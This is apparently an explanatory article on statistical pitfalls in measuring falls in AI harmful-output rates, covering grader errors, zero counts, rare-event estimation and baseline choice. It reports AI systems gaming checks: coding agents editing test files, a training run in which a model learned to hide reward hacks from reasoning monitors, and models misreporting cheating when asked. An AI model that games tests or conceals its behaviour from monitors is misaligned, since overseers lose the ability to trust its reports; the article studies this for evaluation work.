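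False alarms barely affect the percentage-point change, because they appear in both rates and cancel when the tester subtracts one from the other. The measured difference is (s − f) times the true difference, which here is 0.995 × −0.09, or about −0.0896 percentage points.

A grader that misses harmful replies has the reverse effect. If it flags half of them and never flags a harmless one, both measured rates are half the true rates. The percent change is still correct, but the percentage-point change is half its true size.

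| Grader, for a true fall from 0.1% to 0.01% | Measured rates | Percent change | Percentage-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.100% to 0.010% | −90% | −0.090 |
| Misses half of harmful replies | 0.050% to 0.005% | −90% | −0.045 |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies | 0.600% to 0.510% | −15% | −0.090 |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% for the old model, 0.6% for the new | 0.600% to 0.610% | +2% | +0.010 |

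In the bottom row, the grader raises false alarms slightly more often for the new model, perhaps because the new model explains its refusals at greater length. The percentage-point change now has the wrong sign too, because subtracting one rate from the other removes false alarms only when they are equally common for both models.

Testing more prompts doesn't correct the error caused by false flags. With 100,000 prompts per model, a grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of replies from both models would flag about 600 replies from the old model and 510 from the new one. The 95% interval for the reduction would be 4% to 24%, which is fairly narrow but far below the true reduction of 90%.

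If the tester knows s and f, solving the equation for p corrects the measured rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. In the example, the new model's corrected rate is (0.50995% − 0.5%) / 0.995, or 0.01%, which matches its true rate. But q and f are almost equal, so a small error in f causes a large relative error in the corrected rate. If the tester believed that f was 0.49%, the corrected reduction would be 82%. If the tester believed it was 0.51%, the new model's corrected rate would be slightly below zero.

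Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points would mean checking about 1.9 million harmless replies by hand. Checking only the flagged replies, about 1,110 across the two models, takes much less work. That removes the false alarms and leaves 100 harmful replies from the old model and 10 from the new, a reduction of 90% with an interval of 81% to 95%. Checking flagged replies can't recover the harmful ones that the grader missed, but if the grader missed the same share for both models, the percent change is still right.

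Real graders often have false-positive rates well above 0.5%. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the high-scoring grader wrongly flagged 34 of at most 992 harmless replies, a rate of at least 3.4%. At that rate, a true 90% reduction in harmful outputs, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would appear as a reduction of about 2.5%.

Sensitivity can vary even more. Biswas set each prompt-injection detector to flag about 1% of harmless prompts in one collection, then kept that setting for other collections. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. These tools check a model's inputs rather than its outputs, but the same caution applies to graders. A sensitivity measured on last year's harmful replies may be badly wrong for this year's, especially if training has removed the obvious ones.

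The detectors classified the attacks they missed as harmless with an average confidence of at least 99%, so their confidence scores did not reveal the errors. Overall accuracy can hide such errors too. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a grader that marks every reply as harmless is 99.9% accurate but misses every harmful one.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (*EvilGenie*, 2025) found more encouraging results in a narrower setting. They gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the files that test their programs, and compared several detection methods against human review. A language model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Borderline cases are harder to judge, and they may make up much of the cases that remain once a model stops cheating openly.

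### When training changes what the grader can see

A safety measure can lower the measured rate by making harmful behaviour harder to detect. Google found an example in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind described the results in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

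During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have reported a 61% reduction in cheating.

In terms of the grader formula, a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. Such a monitor could have recorded a 28% reduction even if the model had cheated as often as before. If hacks really became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model openly mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number of hacks it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

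Neither log change nor percentage points would reveal the problem, because the measured rate moved in the wrong direction. The correction formula would work only if the tester measured sensitivity again after training. Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. The model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

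Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

A more reliable approach is to design the test so that cheating leaves evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants loopholes in realistic computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a human or a language model judging each run. The planted loopholes are only a sample of the ways an agent might cheat, so Efroni also tests whether warning agents about some loopholes stops them from using others.

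## What can be reported when no harmful output was seen?

When a test finds no harmful outputs, an upper limit on the model's true rate of harmful outputs is more useful than a percentage or log change. Suppose a model gives 3 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts and its successor gives none. Harmful outputs in the test fell by 100%, but many readers will take this to mean that the new model never produces them, which a test of 1,000 prompts can't show. The log change is no better, because it is minus infinity.

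### The rule of three

If the true harmful-output rate is p and the results are independent, the chance of getting no harmful outputs in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no harmful outputs. With a true rate of 1%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a test with no harmful outputs would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

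p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 prompts, the bound is 0.299%. Statisticians usually approximate the formula as 3/n, the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so np is about 3.

| Prompts with no harmful output | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
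| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

For example, Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from Claude Fable 5.1 on none of 100 harmful queries. If the queries were independent, the attacker's true success rate on such queries could still be almost 3%.

The rule also gives the required test size. A developer needs about 30,000 prompts with no harmful outputs to show that a rate is below 0.01%, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. If one output is harmful, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

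A developer should say that the bound is one-sided. The two-sided intervals used for other counts leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which would put the upper end at 0.37% for 0 harmful outputs in 1,000.

The bound is too low if the prompts are related or the grader misses harmful replies. If the 1,000 replies gave only as much information as 182 independent ones, as in the earlier example of repeated prompts, the bound would be about 1.6%. If the replies were independent but the grader caught only half of the harmful ones, the bound would double from 0.3% to 0.6%.

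### Did the rate fall at all?

The new model's upper bound of 0.299% is just below the old model's measured rate of 0.3%, but this doesn't show that the rate fell, because the old model's rate is uncertain too. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 1,000 runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. If both models had a true rate of 0.15%, the old one would have a 19% chance of producing at least 3 harmful outputs, and the new one would have a 22% chance of producing none.

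The coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.25, since three fair coins all land the same way a quarter of the time. If the old model gave *a* harmful outputs and the new model gave none on the same number of prompts, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for the rate ratio is 40^(1/a) − 1. For a = 3 this is 2.42, which would be a 142% increase.

| Harmful outputs | Prompts per model | Measured reduction | 95% interval for the change |
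|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% reduction to 142% increase |
| 30 to 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 87% to 100% reduction |
| 300 to 0 | 100,000 | 100% | 98.8% to 100% reduction |

All three developers could announce a 100% reduction, but only the last two have good evidence of any reduction. The first could instead report "3 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts before, 0 in 1,000 after (95% upper bound 0.3%)", which is hard to misread.

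### When the baseline is zero

If the old model gave no harmful outputs and the new one gives 3 in 1,000, the percent change is undefined, but the rate ratio still has an interval. That interval is the reciprocal of the previous one and runs from 0.41 to infinity, so the true change could be anywhere from a 59% reduction to an increase of any size.

In Anthropic's child-safety tests, the measured rate of harmful outputs rose from zero for Fable 5 to 0.10% for Fable 5.1. Without the number of prompts, readers can't calculate an upper bound on Fable 5's true rate. If Anthropic tested 1,000 prompts, that rate could have been 0.3%, three times the rate measured for Fable 5.1.

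The best remedy for a zero baseline is usually to test the old model on more prompts. Developers normally still have that model, and a few harmful outputs from it are enough to calculate a percentage reduction, though not a precise one.

When neither model gives any harmful outputs, the rate ratio is 0/0 and its interval runs from zero to infinity. Reporting "no change" would be wrong, because one model's true rate could be 0.2% and the other's 0.002%. The developer still knows that both rates are probably below 0.3%, which for many purposes matters more than which model is better.

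### Adding a small number to each count

Medical researchers often get zero counts when they combine trials in a meta-analysis, especially for rare side effects. According to *Systematic review of methods used in meta-analyses*, zero counts occurred in 65 of 166 reviews of adverse or unintended events. Researchers commonly add a small number, called a continuity correction, to the counts so that they can calculate a ratio.

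*Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* gives the usual formulas. If a group has X events among n people, adding c to both the events and the non-events gives a corrected rate of (X + c)/(n + 2c). The standard error also uses the corrected numbers. The table applies these formulas to the fall from 3 to 0 in 1,000 prompts.

| Added to each count | Counts used | Reduction | Log change | 95% interval |
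|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 75% | −1.386 | 97% reduction to 123% increase |
| 0.5 | 3.5 to 0.5 | 86% | −1.946 | 99.3% reduction to 176% increase |
| 0.1 | 3.1 to 0.1 | 97% | −3.434 | 99.99% reduction to 1,651% increase |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but lowering the correction from 1 to 0.1 moves the log change by about 2. By comparison, with a correction of 0.5, a baseline of 2 harmful outputs instead of 3 would move it by only 0.34. The correction therefore affects the result more than the data do. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* warns that a correction can "swamp the data", and here the new model's entire count comes from the correction.

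A smaller correction gives a larger reduction and a wider interval. A developer who published only the reduction could bring it as close to 100% as they liked by choosing a small enough correction.

Medical researchers have used a wide range of corrections, most often 0.5. *Comparing clinical and echocardiographic outcomes following valve-sparing versus transannular patch repair*, a review of heart surgery, added 1 event and 2 patients to each group when neither had any events. *Steroid Avoidance or Withdrawal Regimens in Paediatric Kidney Transplantation* used 0.01 for studies with no events. In the example above, 0.01 would give a 99.7% reduction.

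### Tests of different sizes

Adding the same number to both counts can make the rate of harmful outputs appear to fall when the tests differ in size. Suppose the old model gives 0 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts and the new one gives 0 in 10,000. Adding 0.5 to each count makes the rates 0.05% and 0.005%, an apparent reduction of 90%.

*Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* describes two alternatives that Sweeting and colleagues proposed in 2004. The first bases each group's correction on the reciprocal of the other group's size, so the larger group gets the larger correction. In the example, this makes the corrected rates equal and removes the false reduction. The second estimates the effect from trials that had events in both groups and chooses corrections to match, so it can't be used if there are no such trials.

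*Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* uses the first alternative and says that it performs better than adding 0.5, especially when the groups differ in size. But the size of the corrections isn't settled. That paper adds 1 divided by the size of the opposite group, which is 0.001 for a test of 1,000 prompts. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* scales the two corrections to add up to 1, so each is 0.5 when the groups are equal. The fall from 3 to 0 would be a 99.97% reduction under the first version and 86% under the second.

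Researchers also disagree about whether to include trials with no events in either group. Some leave them out because they don't show which treatment has the higher risk. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials* argues for including them, partly because the patients agreed to take part in research and their data should count. The choice can change the conclusion. In one set of trials of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, the effect was statistically significant only when researchers left out the trials with no events.

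An AI developer faces the same choice when a test covers several categories of harm. Suppose there are twenty categories with 1,000 prompts each. The old model gives 3 harmful outputs in one category and none in the others, and the new model gives none at all. The nineteen categories where neither model gave a harmful output don't affect the ratio of new to old harmful outputs, which is 0/3 with or without them. But they lower the upper bound on the new model's average rate from 0.3% to 0.015%, so leaving them out would lose useful evidence.

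### Adding up the counts first

Often a zero count needs no correction. The Mantel–Haenszel method adds up the trials' weighted counts before dividing, so it still works when one trial has a zero. Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, discuss an audit of Cochrane's reviews by Tsujimoto and colleagues. Of 885 meta-analyses that included a zero count, 64% used this method in Cochrane's software, which still added a correction of 0.5 by default.

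The unnecessary correction pulled the results towards no effect. Tsujimoto and colleagues found that it biased the estimated odds ratio by 25% or more in about 30% of cases, and they called for less biased methods in future versions of the software. Ades and colleagues went further, saying the procedure has always been "frankly *incorrect*".

The same bias can arise in AI testing. Suppose the old model gives 3 harmful outputs in each of ten equally large categories, and the new model gives 0 in five of them and 1 in the other five. The total falls from 30 to 5, a reduction of 83%. If the developer adds 0.5 to both models' counts in the five categories with a zero, the total falls from 32.5 to 7.5, a reduction of 77%.

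### Why log(1 + x) gives arbitrary answers

Economists often deal with zeros by taking the logarithm of 1 + x instead of x. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) surveys 133 articles that used logarithms or related methods. Zeros came up in 48 of them, and 48% of those added a constant.

Chen and Roth show in *Logs with zeros?* (2022) that the results of such methods depend on the unit of measurement. One of their tables compares estimates based on log(1 + Y) with estimates based on log(1 + 100Y), which is the same calculation with Y measured in a unit one hundredth the size. This dependence matters for a fall from 3 to 0 in 1,000 prompts.

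| Unit for the rate | Old and new values | Change in ln(1 + x) | Reduction it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | 0.003 to 0 | −0.003 | 0.3% |
| Percent | 0.3 to 0 | −0.262 | 23% |
| Per 1,000 prompts | 3 to 0 | −1.386 | 75% |
| Per million prompts | 3,000 to 0 | −8.007 | 99.97% |

Ordinary log change is the same in any unit. With log(1 + x), a zero stays at zero in every unit, but the other value grows as the unit gets smaller. When that value is large, making the unit 100 times smaller adds about 4.6 to the size of the change.

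The inverse hyperbolic sine, another popular replacement for the logarithm, has the same defect. It also equals zero at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values. In the example, it gives a change of −0.296 if the rates are in percent and −1.818 if they are per 1,000 prompts.

The normalized average treatment effect avoids the problem by dividing the average change by the average baseline. When the categories of harm are equally large, this is the percent change in the total number of harmful outputs. It doesn't depend on the unit, and it is defined as long as the old model gave a harmful output in at least one category.

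### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If each model is estimated separately, with a prior in which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average of the updated distribution after x harmful outputs in n prompts is (x + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 4/1,002, or 0.40%, for the old model and 1/1,002, or 0.10%, for the new one.

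The ratio of these averages is 0.25, the same as after a continuity correction of 1. The heart surgery review's correction, which adds 1 event and 2 patients, is therefore equivalent to this prior. Adding 0.5 to both the harmful and harmless counts is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior, another common choice that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

The Bayesian approach also gives a probability for any size of change. With the first prior, and when harmful outputs are rare, the probability that the rate ratio is above r is about 1/(1 + r)^4. Setting r to 1 gives a 1 in 16 chance that the new model is worse, and so about a 94% chance that it is safer. The median estimate is an 81% reduction, and the true change has a 95% chance of lying between a 99.4% reduction and a 51% increase.

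These figures depend on the prior, just as the corrected ratios depend on the correction. The chance that the new model is safer is about 97% with the Jeffreys prior and above 99% with a prior equivalent to adding 0.1. A prior that treats a 90% harmful-output rate as at least as likely as a 0.1% rate also doesn't match what anyone believes about a modern model. If the new model is a light update of the old one, their rates are probably similar, so treating them as unrelated exaggerates the likely change.

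The upper bound depends much less on the prior. With the uniform prior, there is a 95% chance that the new model's rate is below 0.299%, almost exactly the rule-of-three figure. A developer who publishes a Bayesian estimate of the reduction should state the prior and show how the estimate changes under another reasonable one.

### How accurate must a very low rate be?

A developer may want to estimate a very low rate instead of reporting an upper bound. At a true rate of 0.001%, a million ordinary prompts would produce about 10 harmful outputs. Researchers have developed several methods that need less sampling, but they are useful for a safety comparison only if their estimates are accurate enough to support a log change.

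If each model's estimated rate has a standard error of s on the natural log scale, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the log change is √2 × s. To distinguish a halving from no change at the usual 95% level, 1.96 × √2 × s must be below ln 2 (0.693), so s must be below 0.25. This means each estimate must typically be within a factor of about 1.3 of the truth. To detect a tenfold reduction, each must typically be within a factor of about 2.3.

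### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets more harmful outputs by drawing replies from an altered, less safe model, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful reply with probability 0.0001 and the altered one gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 replies, the altered model will produce it about 100 times. Each one counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a harmful reply. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the real model's probability. In 500 replies from the real model, there is a 95% chance that the harmful reply would never appear.

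If p(x) is the real model's probability of reply x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the sampled replies. A harmful reply x is sampled with probability q(x) and weighted by p(x)/q(x), so it contributes p(x) on average.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five open-weight models, using 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They first showed that checking a single reply per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful replies. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply complied with 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

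To build the altered model, they compared the target model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. They also mixed in the original model's predictions and could switch back to the original after the first few words. This kept the altered model close enough to the original for the weights to be stable. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

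Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest probabilities. The plain-sampling estimates used 10,000 replies per request, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 rests on a single harmful reply. Its exact 95% interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. When the probability is below about 0.16%, the typical error of the plain-sampling estimate is itself above 25%. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies, so it can't confirm estimates such as 5 in a trillion, which the method gave for Phi-4 on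 one request.

The method requires the model's weights, a reliable grader and a fixed set of prompts. The altered model must also be able to give every kind of harmful reply that the original gives. If it rarely gives one of them, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. The probability of a harmful reply also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one paraphrase of it.

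Importance sampling may not be worth using to estimate the average rate over a fixed set of prompts. Taking 500 samples for each of 313 requests requires 156,500 replies. If the average harmful-output rate is 0.1%, the same number of ordinary replies would include about 157 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 8%. Importance sampling is more useful for estimating the risk of a single prompt, or when the average rate is far lower. In those cases it could support a log change, but only if the developer first showed that the method's errors were small enough on both models.

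### Rare words in small models

In Wu and Hilton's tests of rare tokens, only the inputs were random, because the models always gave the most likely next token. The tests used models with one to four layers and eight types of input, such as strings of code or Spanish words.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling used inputs altered to make a chosen token more likely. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare event. In one version, they split each set of internal numbers into two parts and paired every first part with every second part. This turned about 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones, but it treated the two parts as independent.

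Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton give an example where it would fail. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling estimates the probability as zero whenever its search finds no suitable input, which often happened for the rarest tokens.

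Parulekar and Liu, who designed the scoring formula that stays finite at zero, also tested a new method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. It starts with the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and keeps those closest to producing the chosen token. It then explores similar values and repeats the selection with a stricter cutoff. To get the final probability, it multiplies the shares that pass each stage.

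They ran this method and the recombination method five times on each of 264 cases. Repeated runs typically agreed to within about 25%, but one standard deviation of the error across tokens was a factor of 5 to about 1,300 for this method, depending on the model and type of input, and a factor of 4 to 63 for the recombination method. Close agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that an estimate is right.

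The errors depend partly on assumptions about extreme values. In a check on 12 tokens with the hardest type of input, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when the assumed distribution was a bell curve, but none were when it allowed many extreme values. Errors this large rule out reporting a log change between two unrelated estimates. They might partly cancel if a developer used the same method for the same behaviour in two similar models, but neither paper tested that. Both papers also studied single tokens, which a developer could block.

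### Models that can only be queried

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used a similar staged method that needs only a model's replies. It estimated how often random prompts led to replies of at least 20,000 tokens or to extreme repetition, but didn't measure harmful content.

Their method uses a second, "surrogate" model to turn random numbers into prompts. It starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest or most repetitive replies, and explores variations on them. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the top tenth of replies had at least 637 tokens, and in the next stage the top tenth had at least 1,267. In the last stage, 93% of replies passed 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate of replies that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%, based on 2,800 replies.

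Eshra and colleagues say that as few as 200 replies can be enough, but this was true only when at least 10% of prompts triggered the behaviour. Rarer cases took 1,900 to 3,700 replies. The method used 3,700 replies to estimate a 0.0335% probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give a very long reply at its high reasoning setting. Plain sampling with that many replies would be expected to find about one very long reply.

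Each stage explores variations on the same few prompts, so its samples are not independent, and the relative error of the Sonnet estimate is larger than it would be if they were. With independent samples, it would be about 17%, small enough to detect a halving. The researchers compared their method with plain sampling in four cases, and its average estimate fell within the plain-sampling interval each time. They don't claim to have shown that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

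The results also depend heavily on the source of the prompts. Changing the surrogate model lowered Nemotron Nano's probability of a very long reply from 54.5% to 0.93%. A log change would make sense only if both models being compared received prompts from the same source, and even then it would describe strings of tokens unlike most users' requests. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. Length works well, but a grader that only marks replies as harmful or harmless gives no intermediate scores.

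### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to try to predict failures in large-scale use from a much smaller test.

1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be above zero even if no sampled reply does.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
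3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, for example, read off the score that only 1 prompt in 100,000 should reach.

The line is based on extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as prompts in real use, and that the riskiest prompts follow the pattern the theory predicts. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate the first assumption.

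In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling many full replies takes a lot of compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error for the riskiest prompt was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

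The average error was lower, a factor of about 1.5, in a smaller experiment that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold change but not a halving. However, this figure applies to the probability of a harmful reply to the single riskiest prompt, not to the harmful-output rate over all prompts.

Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to predict which of two models, an expensive one or a cheap one, would write the more effective attack prompt for the same total cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, rising to 79% when the two attacks' chances of success differed by more than a hundredfold. A developer could use such a forecast to find a risk missed by a test that produced no harmful outputs. But a method that is wrong about one time in five, even when the difference is more than a hundredfold, can't support a claim that harmful outputs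 fell by half.

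## Which baseline, prompts and attempts does the rate cover?

The percentage reduction reported for the same model update can vary widely depending on which earlier model the tester compares it with, which prompts the tester uses and how many attempts each prompt gets. This is true even when both models' rates are far from zero and the counts are large.

### Nine figures for one update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update led to an estimated 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's guidelines in real conversations. OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate replies and ran automated tests on difficult conversations.

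| Reduction in undesired replies | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Hard test sets, compared with August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 89% (73% to 8%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% (23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 94% (50% to 3%) |

OpenAI published the hard-test results as increases in the share of compliant replies (from 27% to 92%, 77% to 91% and 50% to 97%), which the last column converts to reductions in non-compliant replies. The test also affects which of the three areas improved most. Suicide and self-harm improved most according to the clinicians and least on the hard test sets.

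The baselines differ too. OpenAI measured changes in real conversations against the version of GPT-5 it released on August 15, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the automated tests also compared the August and October versions. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

Combining these results would be a mistake because the two tests used different conversations and different graders. For psychosis and mania, the new model's rate of undesired replies was 0.61 times GPT-4o's in one test and 0.35 times that of August's GPT-5 in the other. Dividing 0.61 by 0.35 gives 1.74, but this is not good evidence that August's GPT-5 gave 74% more undesired replies than GPT-4o. Subtracting log changes would give the same unsupported result.

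The hard test sets, each with more than 1,000 conversations, probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean.

The reduction also depends on what counts as a bad reply. The addendum counts replies with content that OpenAI prohibits, and it splits self-harm into two tests. Acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in one test and from 80.5% to 89.0% in the other, so bad replies fell by 47% and 44%. The blog post's figures for the same topic and the same two models give a 61% fall.

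The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, and their disagreements may explain part of the gap between their figures and the automated ones. If two clinicians agree 74% of the time and their disagreements are random mistakes, each misjudges about 15% of replies. Mistakes at that rate would turn a true fall from 73% to 8% into a measured fall from 66% to 21%, which is a 68% reduction. This is still far more than the clinicians' 39%, so the different baseline and conversations probably matter too.

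The figures for real conversations are the most relevant to ChatGPT's users. They are also the only figures in the table that depend on how well OpenAI can find the right conversations among billions of messages.

### How often the conversations arise

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure measures how often such conversations arise, not how often the model handles them badly, which is the rate that fell by 65%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the 0.07% by roughly 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 people, most of whom may have received good replies.

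OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show signs of psychosis or mania. To estimate the number of bad replies, a reader also needs the share of replies to these messages that are bad, which OpenAI didn't publish for real traffic. Suppose each of these messages gets one reply, and the share of bad replies was 20% before the update and 7% after. Bad replies would then fall from 20 per million messages to 7.

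| Rate of bad replies | Before | After | Percent change | Percentage-point change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among messages with signs of psychosis or mania | 20% | 7% | −65% | −13 |
| Among all messages | 0.002% | 0.0007% | −65% | −0.0013 |

The baseline is near zero only in the second row, although both rows describe the same replies.

The number of people harmed also depends on how many such conversations there are. If those conversations became twice as common after the update, the number of bad replies would fall by only 30%, even though the rate fell by 65%.

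These conversations are hard to detect because they are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them. If OpenAI broadened its detector between two measurements and picked up more harmless conversations, the measured rate of bad replies would fall even if the model hadn't changed. OpenAI says its methods are still changing and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

### Previous release, unprotected model or no model

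OpenAI compared its update with earlier models, as Google does in its model cards. This comparison shows whether a product has improved. Comparing a model with and without its safeguards shows how much the safeguards reduce harmful outputs, and comparing the world with and without the model shows how much danger the model adds.

Without the model, there are no outputs to count, so testers need another measure, such as the share of people who can complete a dangerous task. Risk managers call the difference from a baseline "marginal risk". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which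 they use.

The choice of baseline matters because small increases accumulate. Suppose 1% of people could complete some dangerous task with 2023 technology, and each of ten new models multiplies that share by 1.2. No model adds more than about 1 percentage point compared with its predecessor, but by the tenth model the share has risen from the 2023 baseline of 1% to 6.2%. The log changes of +0.182 per model sum to the full +1.823, but someone has to keep the whole series and add it up to find that total.

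*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that it is unclear whether a baseline that includes current AI should count the company's own models or only its competitors'. A company that counts its own models can make each new release appear to add little risk.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least 6 of 13 published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons between a company and its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards on one model do little good if a similar model lacks them. Williams and colleagues reply that some harms, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of users, so weakening a second model's safeguards would add to those harms. They also doubt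 that a company can reliably judge a competitor's safeguards from outside.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards. A model may have a low harmful-output rate because its safeguards work or because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous. In the second case, the low rate is weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would work on a more capable successor.

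*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), from the safety group FAR.AI, illustrates this with four models. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. The researchers couldn't test the models without their safeguards, so the knowledge questions are only a stand-in for that measurement.

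### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers, and block dangerous exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) measured their effect on jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons information. The attack success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. Anthropic's announcement gave the second figure as 4.4%, which makes the reduction about 82 percentage points, or 95% in relative terms.

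With such a high baseline, the percentage reduction is very stable. The test set had 5,681 jailbreak attempts, so if each system faced all of them, successes fell from about 4,890 to about 250. If the attempts were independent, the interval for the reduction would be about 94.2% to 95.5%, but the true uncertainty is larger because they all targeted the same ten questions.

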